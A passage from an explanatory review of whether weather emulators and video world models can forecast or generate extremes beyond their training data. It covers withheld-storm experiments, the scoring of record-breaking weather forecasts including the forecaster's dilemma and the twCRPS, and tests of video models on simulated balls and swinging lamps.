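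GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which were plentiful in its training data. Similar storms between 20 and 50 degrees north had produced as much as 126 millimetres in 12 hours. Even the Dubai storm's unusual feature, a strong flow of moist air from the south, was unprecedented only locally. The wind and the humidity had each been as high there before, but not in that combination.

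Sun and colleagues tested whether GraphCast could draw on distant regions by calculating how much its rainfall forecast for Dubai would change with a small change to each input. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This is weak evidence for translocation, because a network can respond to distant weather without having learned anything useful from distant storms. It could also transfer what it has learned between regions without such long-range links, since it applies the same weights in many places.

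A further experiment provides stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues briefly retrained GraphCast on altered data for 2008 to 2017, because training it from scratch would have taken too much computing. They capped rainfall at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in similar storms outside the Dubai area and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The retrained model's rainfall forecast for the 2024 Dubai storm dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres. The cap should have made no difference if GraphCast had learned only from local storms. The model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

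The experiment shows that rainfall amounts in distant storms affect the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence on whether GraphCast can extrapolate, because the cap puts false values in the training data. A storm that produced 80 millimetres is recorded as 30, so the network learns that even the strongest storms of this type bring only 30. The cyclone experiment left strong cyclones out of the data without adding false values.

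A model can forecast an event poorly even when the event is within the global range of its training data. Sun and colleagues examined the five strongest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought roughly 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included heavier rain. The forecasts were too low partly because such storms are rare and networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Squared error also favours smooth forecasts, partly because it penalises a misplaced downpour twice, once where the forecast rain did not fall and once where rain fell that was not forecast. Smoothing probably also explains most of FuXi's shortfall in Dubai, since its forecasts lose more detail the further ahead they go.

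### A generator that reached the withheld storms

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* presents StormGen, a rainfall generator that Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built from hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas for 2015 to 2024. The maps come from a weather model that takes in radar and other observations, so they are estimates, like ERA5. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm and a few numbers describing the desired storm, such as its duration and peak rainfall. One network estimates the rest of the storm, and a diffusion model then adds realistic variation to all the remaining hours at once.

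For the withheld-hazard test, Tsao and colleagues set the boundary so that the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall fell beyond it. There were 96 such storm windows, each with 32 generated versions. For a typical window, 34.4 per cent of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's duration and its peak. If a storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 millimetres an hour, for example, a version would count if it lasted 32 to 50 hours and peaked at 64 to 100 millimetres an hour. The percentage varied between storms but did not fall systematically for the most severe ones.

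In a separate run, StormGen produced 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey, the withheld storm that flooded Houston in 2017, from a single hour of its rainfall and requested storm characteristics. The continuations lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record, and brought rain in repeated bursts, as the real storm did. Over two river catchments north of central Houston, the median rainfall in the first 24 hours was 268 millimetres, about 60 per cent more than the 168 millimetres in the reference data. One in ten continuations exceeded about 460 millimetres. The reference value was within the range of the continuations, but StormGen also tends to make other storms too long and too wet.

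This tendency complicates the main result, because a generator that exaggerates storms will push some of them over any boundary, whether or not it has learned how severe storms behave. The boundary also applied to combinations of duration and peak, so the retained data may have included storms that lasted as long as some withheld ones, and others that peaked as high. To produce those withheld storms, the generator would mainly need to combine durations and peaks it had already seen, rather than extrapolate to larger values. Tsao and colleagues do not report a control trained with the 96 windows included, so it is unclear how much removing them worsened the generator's output.

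StormGen also had an advantage over FourCastNet because Tsao and colleagues set its controls for extreme storms. They defined this setting from the retained training data and gave StormGen no information about the particular storm's duration or peak. Training had penalized StormGen whenever its output did not match the requested characteristics, so it had learned to follow such requests. The test therefore shows that StormGen can continue a storm as an extreme one when its controls request one, but not that it can predict from the first six hours which storms will become extreme.

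For the same reason, people can learn little from StormGen's output about how often such storms occur. Suppose half of its extreme storms bring more than 300 millimetres. If a storm of this kind comes once in 50 years, one with more than 300 millimetres should come about once in 100 years; if it comes once in 200 years, the figure is about once in 400. StormGen would generate the same storms in both cases. Generating more of them does not help, because many continuations of one storm's opening hours are not independent observations of the climate. Tsao and colleagues therefore want users to treat them as scenarios, not as extra years of record. They recommend the storms for stress tests, but say that their frequency and size need correction before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

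Testing the frequencies of generated extremes requires a far longer record than any rainfall archive provides, but a physics-based model can supply one. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) describes such a test for heat. The researchers trained a generator on 36 years of a 1,000-year climate simulation and compared the generated extremes with 660 withheld years. They repeated this with six different training periods. The method can show whether a generator gets frequencies right in the simulated climate, but the real climate may differ.

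### Why FourCastNet failed and StormGen did not

An important part of the explanation is probably that StormGen was asked for an extreme storm. It only had to produce a plausible one, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a cyclone would become severe, with no examples of this in its training data.

How each model builds a forecast may also matter. FourCastNet makes a five-day forecast in 20 steps, each starting from the previous step's output. If each step pulls the storm slightly towards familiar pressures, the effect accumulates. StormGen avoids this feedback by generating all the hours together. It also draws random samples, some of which can be far more severe than the average, while each FourCastNet network produces only one forecast for each starting state.

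StormGen also had a narrower task, producing only rainfall over one region, whereas FourCastNet had to predict 20 strongly interacting atmospheric variables across the globe. The two studies also measured success differently. Sun and colleagues compared the forecasts with the storm's actual pressure as it developed, while Tsao and colleagues counted how many of 32 versions came close in duration and peak, which does not require the rain to fall in the right place at the right hour.

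Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time. StormGen can run without a description of the desired storm, so Tsao and colleagues could repeat their test without the extreme setting. If the generated storms stayed inside the boundary, the extreme setting would account for much of the original success. Researchers could also remove strong cyclones from the training data of a probabilistic weather emulator to see whether random sampling alone can get past the boundary.

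Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, train models on data without extreme events but require the output to match prescribed statistics for a measure of how extreme an event is. These statistics can come from expert knowledge or other data. The models can generate unprecedented extremes, but these will be misleading if the statistics are wrong.

Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong cyclones from physics-based simulations to FourCastNet's training data. Researchers would still have to fit the simulated cyclones into realistic global weather. Giving rare examples more weight, a common remedy for unbalanced data, cannot help if there are no examples.

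A withheld-hazard test is therefore more informative about a simulator when it gives the model the same information its users will. An engineer studying how a drainage system copes with an extreme storm can request one, as Tsao and colleagues did, but a forecaster can't, because they don't yet know whether the storm will become extreme.

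## How scoring changes the verdict on record-breaking weather

Retraining a large emulator without its most dangerous examples takes a great deal of computing. A test that needs less computing is to check how well finished emulators forecast weather that broke local records after their training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* and concluded that emulators have a systematic problem with extrapolation. In October 2026, two studies found that newer emulators mostly forecast records better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The emulators had improved, but much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the forecasts.

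### A quarter of a million broken records

Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the emulators they tested. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica, they noted the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each calendar month. Anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

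They compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast without probabilities. Over all days in 2020, the three learned models usually had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. On the record-breaking cases alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. Its advantage was largest at short lead times.

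The emulators' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records, as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. The emulators also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

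The emulators tended to forecast records in the same cases. Zhang and colleagues infer that they make mistakes on the same events, possibly because they learned from the same data. Their agreement is weak evidence for this, because any two competent forecasts of the same weather will often agree.

Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the research, points out in the same article that the three emulators belong to an older generation and that newer ones forecast probabilities.

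### Why the best single forecast is an average

Developers often train deterministic emulators to minimise squared error, which favours an average of the possible futures. A short calculation shows why. Let Y be tomorrow's temperature, I the information available today and x the forecast. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − x)² | I] = Var(Y | I) + (E[Y | I] − x)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance of Y. The other term is zero only when x equals the conditional mean, E[Y | I], which is the average of all the temperatures that could follow from today's weather. HRES, by contrast, is a single run of the physical equations, so it shows one possible future and can keep that future's extremes.

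The average of the possible futures gets milder at longer lead times, because those futures spread out. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) measured this smoothing in six emulators' forecasts for 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the smallest average temperature error, but over most of the globe its forecasts varied 25 to 75 per cent less over time than the weather in ERA5. It uses a separate network for days 10 to 15, and its maps suddenly lose fine detail when that network takes over. All six emulators correctly predicted a smaller share of extreme heat than ECMWF's physics-based model did.

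Smoothing also reduces the number of records an emulator forecasts. *Beyond the record*, a reply to Zhang and colleagues by Van Velthoven, Decancq and others, includes a count of forecast records for 2020 on a coarser grid. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast about 4,400 and 4,700 at the same lead times.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a perfect conditional mean looks too low if an evaluator keeps only the extreme outcomes. Suppose the available information implies that tomorrow's temperature follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and that the local record is 40. The best single forecast is 37, and over many such days its errors average zero. Now suppose the evaluator looks only at days that broke the record, and then only at days that broke it by larger margins:

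| Days the evaluator keeps | Share of all such days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 degrees | 6.7 per cent | 40.9 | 3.9 too low |
| Above 41 degrees | 2.3 per cent | 41.7 | 4.7 too low |
| Above 42 degrees | 0.6 per cent | 42.6 | 5.6 too low |

The forecast is 37 in every row, but it looks worse further down the table because the evaluator has excluded more of the mild outcomes that the forecast also had to allow for. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens with other distributions too, so errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken do not by themselves show that an emulator has a cap.

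A real evaluation pools days with different forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple model in which the outcome is Y = μ + ε and the forecaster knows μ but not ε. Both are Gaussian with a mean of 0, and their variances are 1 − σ² and σ², so σ² is the share of the variation that nobody can predict. Among all days with an outcome of y, the perfect forecast μ averages (1 − σ²)y. It therefore falls short by σ²y on average, and this shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the outcome is.

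The shortfall is smaller when the weather is more predictable. The perfect forecast falls 2 short of an outcome of 3 if two thirds of the variation is unpredictable, but only 0.3 short if a tenth is. Two-day temperature forecasts are usually accurate, so this effect should be fairly small for them. But HRES's advantage on records was largest at short lead times, so the effect is unlikely to explain the whole result.

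Judging forecasts only after extreme events also rewards exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases, with two thirds of the variation unpredictable, and compared the perfect forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the perfect forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist forecast 6.96. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. They call this the forecaster's dilemma, because always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasters only after disasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that the forecaster is not penalised for exaggerating when the disaster fails to happen, because nobody evaluates the forecast.

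Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing a version of GraphCast built for operational use with HRES only in cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had smaller errors. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the dilemma, and an ideal conditional mean based on the same information should have beaten HRES, because no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error. The check is therefore some of the best evidence that GraphCast had a real weakness, though the result also depends on which data count as the truth.

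### Two versions of the truth

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the emulators against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. Researchers often do this to test each model against the kind of data it was built on. But the two datasets often show different records. On Van Velthoven and colleagues' coarser grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the operational analysis had 4,102, with only 2,548 in common.

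To isolate the effect, Van Velthoven and colleagues kept the same forecasts and the same ERA5 records and changed only the data they used to measure the errors:

| Model | Heat error against ERA5 | Heat error against the analysis | Wind error against ERA5 | Wind error against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
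| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

(Root-mean-square errors two days ahead, in degrees Celsius for heat and metres per second for wind, from *Beyond the record*.)

For heat records, every emulator beats HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beats every emulator when scored against the analysis. The ranking also reverses in cases where HRES and an emulator both forecast a heat record, so selecting cases by outcome cannot be the cause. For wind records that occurred, HRES has smaller errors with either dataset.

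The ranking of GraphCast and HRES by hits and false alarms also depends on which dataset is used to define heat records. With ERA5, 74 per cent of GraphCast's record forecasts were correct, and they predicted 34 per cent of the records that occurred, compared with 35 and 25 per cent for HRES. With the analysis, the figures were 40 and 40 per cent for GraphCast and 44 and 68 per cent for HRES.

Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same data, the operational analysis, and HRES again performed best. That choice of data probably favours HRES. But GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on that analysis for 2016 to 2021, which includes both test years, and it still performed worse than HRES. A lack of training on the reference data therefore cannot fully explain the result.

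### Scores that count false alarms

A probabilistic forecast gives the chances of different outcomes rather than a single number. It can give 37 degrees as the most likely temperature and still give a 7 per cent chance of breaking the record. Statisticians judge such forecasts with proper scores, which are designed so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

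The Brier score measures whether a forecast gave a suitable probability to an event:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a record is 10 per cent. A forecaster who says 10 per cent has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while one who says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the evaluator keeps only the days on which the record fell, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the exaggerator still scores 0.25, so the exaggerator appears to be better.

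The Brier score ignores how far the weather went past the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) includes this by adding up the Brier score for every level above a threshold u:

twCRPS = ∫ (P(z) − o(z))² dz, for z from u to infinity

P(z) is the forecast probability of exceeding level z, and o(z) is 1 if the observed value exceeded it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and two of an ensemble's ten members reach 42 while the rest stay below 40. If the temperature reaches 43, the score is 0.8² × 2 + 1² × 1 = 2.28. The second term penalizes the forecast for giving no chance to anything above 42. If the temperature only reaches 38, the score is 0.2² × 2 = 0.08, a small penalty for forecasting a 20% chance of a record. The evaluator averages the score over all days, including those without a record.

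Researchers can apply such scores to a deterministic model if they first turn its forecasts into probabilities. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this for 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* by checking what weather occurred when a model issued similar values. If 41 degrees often follows a forecast of 37, a forecaster can treat 37 as a warning. With this correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they tested.

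However, the correction was fitted to the test year itself, including its records, and it can assign probability only to values in the data used for fitting. If fitted to earlier years at the same place, it would assign no probability to anything beyond the highest value in those years. GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about records, but a forecaster might therefore not have been able to use it in advance.

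*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines forecasts of record-breaking weather in 2022. Every model started from the operational analysis and was scored against it. Biegert and colleagues report that HRES was best when the evaluation kept only observed records. On the corrected score, which includes all cases, HRES was best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. The emulators' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. The models were about equally good at telling extreme cases from ordinary ones, and differed mainly in how much their forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

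### Emulators that forecast probabilities

The main experiment in *Beyond the record* compares four probabilistic emulators with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS. The emulators are ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 (also known as FGN) and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts over land in 2022, using records set between 1979 and 2021 as thresholds. They then raised each threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month.

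Skill here is the percentage by which an emulator's average twCRPS is lower than that of IFS-ENS. For heat two days ahead, the four emulators had skill of 18 to 34 per cent at the record and 55 to 62 per cent at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the corresponding ranges were 2 to 10 per cent and 26 to 46 per cent. The emulators also beat IFS-ENS on cold records in almost every comparison, although their advantage did not always grow with the margin beyond the record.

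Results for wind were more mixed. ArchesWeatherGen beat IFS-ENS at every margin and lead time. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 beat IFS-ENS at the record, but were about 5 per cent worse at two standard deviations beyond it with a ten-day lead time. GenCast-mini was worse than IFS-ENS throughout, by 29 per cent at the record with a two-day lead time.

The rising skill for heat is only weak evidence that emulators can extrapolate far beyond the record. Of 5,129 heat-record cases in ERA5, only 28 were more than two standard deviations beyond the record, and several of those may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement at that threshold came from cases where the heat did not reach it. IFS-ENS gave such extremes about eight times the probability their observed frequency justified, so an emulator could gain a lot of skill by raising fewer false alarms.

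WeatherNext 2's twCRPS for these heat extremes was 61 per cent better than that of IFS-ENS, but its temperature forecasts scored 18 per cent worse on the 28 cases that occurred. Selecting only those cases brings back the forecaster's dilemma, so the second figure does not show that IFS-ENS was the better forecast. But it does mean that the emulator's good twCRPS is little evidence that it predicts extreme heat well when it occurs. The evidence is more direct for cold extremes at the same distance beyond the record, where all four emulators did better than IFS-ENS two days ahead on the cases that occurred.

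The verdict also depends on the choice of reference data. Scored against the operational analysis, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini generally did worse than IFS-ENS on heat at the record, but usually did better far beyond it. For ordinary temperatures two days ahead, these three were 43 to 61 per cent worse than IFS-ENS, while WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on that analysis, was 31 per cent better. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growing advantage for heat may come from using ERA5 to define the records, since ERA5 has a slightly different climate from ECMWF's current model.

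### A second study of record heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast on heat in 2022, using a finer grid and the operational analysis as the reference. They also included a version of IFS-ENS with the kind of statistical correction that weather services apply before issuing forecasts. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw IFS-ENS's Brier score by 24 per cent, GenCast by 21 per cent and the corrected IFS-ENS by 14 per cent.

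Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the raw IFS-ENS, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. IFS-ENS gave records too little probability in this study, where they occurred about one and a half times as often as it forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues had found that IFS-ENS gave far too much probability, but they studied much more extreme heat and used ERA5 as the reference.

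Wessel and colleagues also compared HRES with the average of IFS-ENS. On record days, HRES was warmer than the average in more than 80 per cent of cases, and its errors were much smaller. Both come from the same physics-based model, so the use of physics cannot explain this advantage. HRES's higher resolution may help, but an average of many forecasts will usually be milder than a single one. Comparing HRES with GraphCast mixes this averaging effect with any real difference between physics-based and learned models.

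When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed, and IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. They therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 per cent better than IFS-ENS's at 72 hours and 19 per cent better at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the emulators' ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for IFS-ENS. The stations are not fully independent evidence, because both ERA5 and the operational analysis use their data.

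### What survives, and what safety evaluators can copy

Zhang and colleagues' practical warning still holds for the models they tested. A forecaster who relied on single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi in 2020 would have received too few warnings of records, and HRES was better on the wind records that occurred under either reference. Their broader explanation, that emulators have a structural problem with extrapolation, is not established, because averaging, selection and the choice of reference can each produce part of the pattern. Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models better on records, but note that almost all the evaluations they reviewed used deterministic emulators trained on squared error.

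The October studies refute the general claim that emulators cannot forecast beyond local records, most clearly for temperature. They do not show that emulators can forecast an event more extreme than any in their training data, because an emulator may be able to forecast a local record by applying what it learned from similar events elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data, but neither October study removed a hazard in this way.

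People who test vehicles or robots can also score all cases. Suppose two simulators predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road in 1,000 recordings of a vehicle approaching, and the pedestrian does so in 10 of them. One simulator predicts 9 of the 10 but raises 491 false alarms. The other predicts 7 and raises 20. On the 10 dangerous cases alone, the first looks better, but over all 1,000 it makes 492 errors and the other makes 23. A missed pedestrian may matter far more than a false alarm, but evaluators need to count both to weigh one against the other.

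Evaluators should report the dangerous cases separately, as Van Velthoven and colleagues did, because a good overall score can come almost entirely from uneventful ones. A near-collision filmed for ten seconds should count as one event, however many frames it fills.

Evaluators can also vary the reference, for example by scoring the same predictions against a camera reconstruction of a near-collision and then against a lidar reconstruction. If the ranking of two simulators reverses, the test does not show which is better. Messori and colleagues recommend a reference independent of all the models, such as station measurements in weather forecasting. For a vehicle, this could be a sensor whose data the simulator's developers did not use in training.

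All these scores require a real outcome, so evaluators can use them to test whether a simulator predicts recorded dangers, but not to check a tornado that an engineer asked the simulator to produce.

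## Whether video models learn physical laws or imitate examples

Users have no real outcome to check against when they ask a simulator to generate a tornado, so they need another reason to trust the result. One possible reason is that the video model, a network that generates video from a text prompt or opening frames, has learned the physical laws that govern the motion, and those laws also hold in new scenes. If the model instead imitates the most similar examples in its training data, it and any driving simulator built on it are reliable only in scenes close to those examples.

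### Balls in a simulated box

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video model learns physical laws or imitates examples. They used a physics program to make short videos of coloured balls on a plain background, because real footage is too cluttered for exact measurement. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways falling under gravity. A diffusion model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the other 29. The researchers trained from scratch the part of the model that predicts motion, so they knew exactly which examples it had learned from.

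The balls in the training videos had speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units, and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. Some test balls were within these ranges and others were outside them, with speeds of up to 6. The error was the average difference between a ball's speed in the generated video and its true speed. For constant motion within the training range, the best model had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the true videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, although the law was only that a ball keeps its speed when nothing touches it.

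More data and larger models reduced the error within the training range but not reliably outside it. Outside that range, a mid-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Pretraining on internet video did not help either. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an open model, on the constant-motion task, its error was 0.05 within the range and 0.91 outside it.

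Further tests suggested that the models were imitating examples, which Kang and colleagues call case-based generalisation. They trained one model only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards the training speeds. When the gap in the training data was narrower, the model mostly kept the right speed. Another model learned from videos of fast balls moving right and mirrored copies in which they moved left. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round, probably because it had matched the ball to a mirrored example.

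They also tested which features decide the match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Similar experiments with other pairs of features found that colour had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape. But when size and velocity varied continuously, the model usually preserved both, so the order is not absolute. If something similar happens in street scenes, a rubbish lorry speeding downhill might slow to a rubbish lorry's usual speed. Nobody has shown this for the large models behind driving simulators.

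### New combinations of familiar objects

The models were better at recombination. Kang and colleagues tested this with a simulator in which a red ball and four other objects, such as jars, bars and sticks, fall and hit each other. The four objects were drawn from eight types, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers held back 10 sets for testing and asked ten people to judge whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

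| Sets of objects in the training data | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 30 | 3 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 60 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

(Results for the largest model, from Kang and colleagues.)

A smaller model trained on all 60 sets produced implausible videos for 24 per cent of the new ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more varied combinations, not just more video. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and quantity, because each added set also added 100,000 videos. The judges also went by first impressions, so the 10 per cent includes only errors that people noticed.

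Even the six-set training data included every pair of object types, so any two types in a new set had already appeared together. Waymo's flooded street may be harder, because the training data may never have shown a car and a floating sofa together.

Contact between objects is also the difficult part in more recent work on world models. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on eight simulated tasks and then changed one feature of each, such as the number of cubes to push. Adding cubes hardly affected the similarity between the predicted and true videos, although cubes sometimes vanished. The error in the moving parts of the picture quadrupled when a robot arm had to reach into a new area, and rose by about half when the size of a cloth changed. With unfamiliar amounts of water, the model predicted the pouring cup's movement correctly. The water levels looked plausible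 but were wrong, and some of the water occasionally disappeared.

*AnyGoal* (2026) reports that movement through free space often transfers to new combinations of situation and action, but movement involving contact transfers much less well. This gap remained even when the model received the objects' physical state directly, so poor vision cannot fully explain it. *UniAction* (2026) presents three long videos that combine types of control, such as a pushing force and a robot's pose, which never occurred together in a training clip. The videos show that such combinations are possible, but three examples are too few to judge how often they work.

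### Lamps in an earthquake

The strongest evidence that video models can learn physical laws comes from a study of hanging lamps. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six pretrained video models using 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. From an opening frame and the ceiling's movement, the models had to generate 12 seconds of the lamp's swing. They were trained only on the standard error for video, with no physics loss, an added penalty for breaking a physical law. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

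The lamp obeys the equation

θ″ + 2ζω · θ′ + ω² · sin θ = −(u″/L) · cos θ

where θ is the angle of the swing, u is the position of the ceiling, L is the lamp's effective length, ζ is the damping and ω² = g/L. A prime marks a rate of change. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, which gives a simpler, linear law in which the time per swing does not depend on the swing's size. At 60 degrees, however, the pull back towards the centre is 17 per cent weaker than the linear law predicts. A lamp released from 60 degrees therefore takes 7.1 per cent longer per swing than one released from 10 degrees.

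Li and colleagues tested three parts of this behaviour. All six models reproduced resonance, meaning that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural rhythm. Five kept the lamp on a circular arc, so that it rose by the right amount at each end of its swing. The same five reproduced the slowing of large swings when given two seconds of true motion to start from. The last result is surprising because the effect was almost absent from the training clips, accounting for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement.

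They also changed the earthquake halfway through a clip by halving the shaking, switching it to another record or stopping it. A model that replayed a stored example would continue with the old motion. A model counted as following an edit if its error was less than half the size of the true change. Wan, the most accurate of the six models, followed 60 of 63 edits. Four others followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest followed 27.

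### How far the lamp tests went beyond the training data

The lamp study tested a much smaller step outside the training range than Kang and colleagues did, so its results do not necessarily contradict theirs. A lamp at rest at 60 degrees was a new starting position, because the lamps in the training clips started out hanging still, but the swing that followed may have been no larger than some in training. About 1 per cent of the two-second training windows contained swings beyond 45 degrees, and Li and colleagues do not give the largest.

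The lamp's length did go outside the training range, with training lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres and test lengths from 0.70 to 1.76. Li and colleagues worked out which length would best explain each generated swing. In every test at the two extreme lengths, this length was outside the training range, on the correct side, for Wan and two other models. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away, so it was not just copying the nearest example. However, the time per swing depends on the square root of the length, so the longest lamp took only 8 per cent longer per swing than any in training, whereas Kang and colleagues tested balls up to 50 per cent faster than any in training.

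The range also refers only to the lamp clips. The six models had already learned from huge collections of video, which probably include many swinging objects. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues trained two models on the lamp clips without a pretrained video generator. These models fitted the clips more closely than Wan and learned the slowing of large swings. However, they went beyond the training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. Wan may therefore have applied what it learned from other swinging objects, which would be closer to translocation than to magnitude extrapolation.

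The study is good evidence that a video model can do more than imitate the nearest example. But the models needed thousands of clips of the same system they were tested on, shown from the side against a black background. Nobody can record thousands of clips of a danger that has never happened, though a physics-based model could sometimes generate them.

### A learned law with the wrong starting point

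Li and colleagues separate three abilities that a single score combines. The model has to reproduce the law, work out the scene's initial state, and carry that state forward through the video, which they call propagation.

A model can fail because its input leaves out part of the lamp's state, as happened with Hunyuan, one of the six models. When Hunyuan was given a single picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed at that angle instead of falling. When it was given two seconds of accurate swinging that ended in the same position, the lamp kept swinging, and large swings took longer, as they should. The physical law was the same in both cases, but a single picture shows position without velocity. Wan was the only model that made large swings take longer when given a single picture, and it did so with only three of the four random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. In three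 of the other models, the swings mostly grew larger over time, which is impossible for a lamp that nothing is pushing.

Much of the remaining error carried over from earlier windows. The models generated the video in six two-second windows, and each window after the first started from the last two seconds of the model's own output. Replacing those frames with true ones removed 61 to 76 per cent of the later horizontal error in a typical case. Li and colleagues also found that increasing the overlap between windows, a technical setting, made the swing die away up to twice as fast in Wan.

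The models also underestimated the effect of brief impacts. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on a block that rocks on a shaking floor, as a wardrobe might, and loses speed each time its base hits the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost only 31 per cent as much speed as it should have, and the figure stayed below half even when each window started from true frames. Compression was not the cause, because the model's compressed video format preserved the impacts. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts may be hard to learn because they are so short, whereas gravity acts on a lamp throughout its swing. Starting from true frames did reduce the average error in the block's position by about a fifth, so average error can improve while the model still gets impacts wrong.

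### Physical information that does not reach the video

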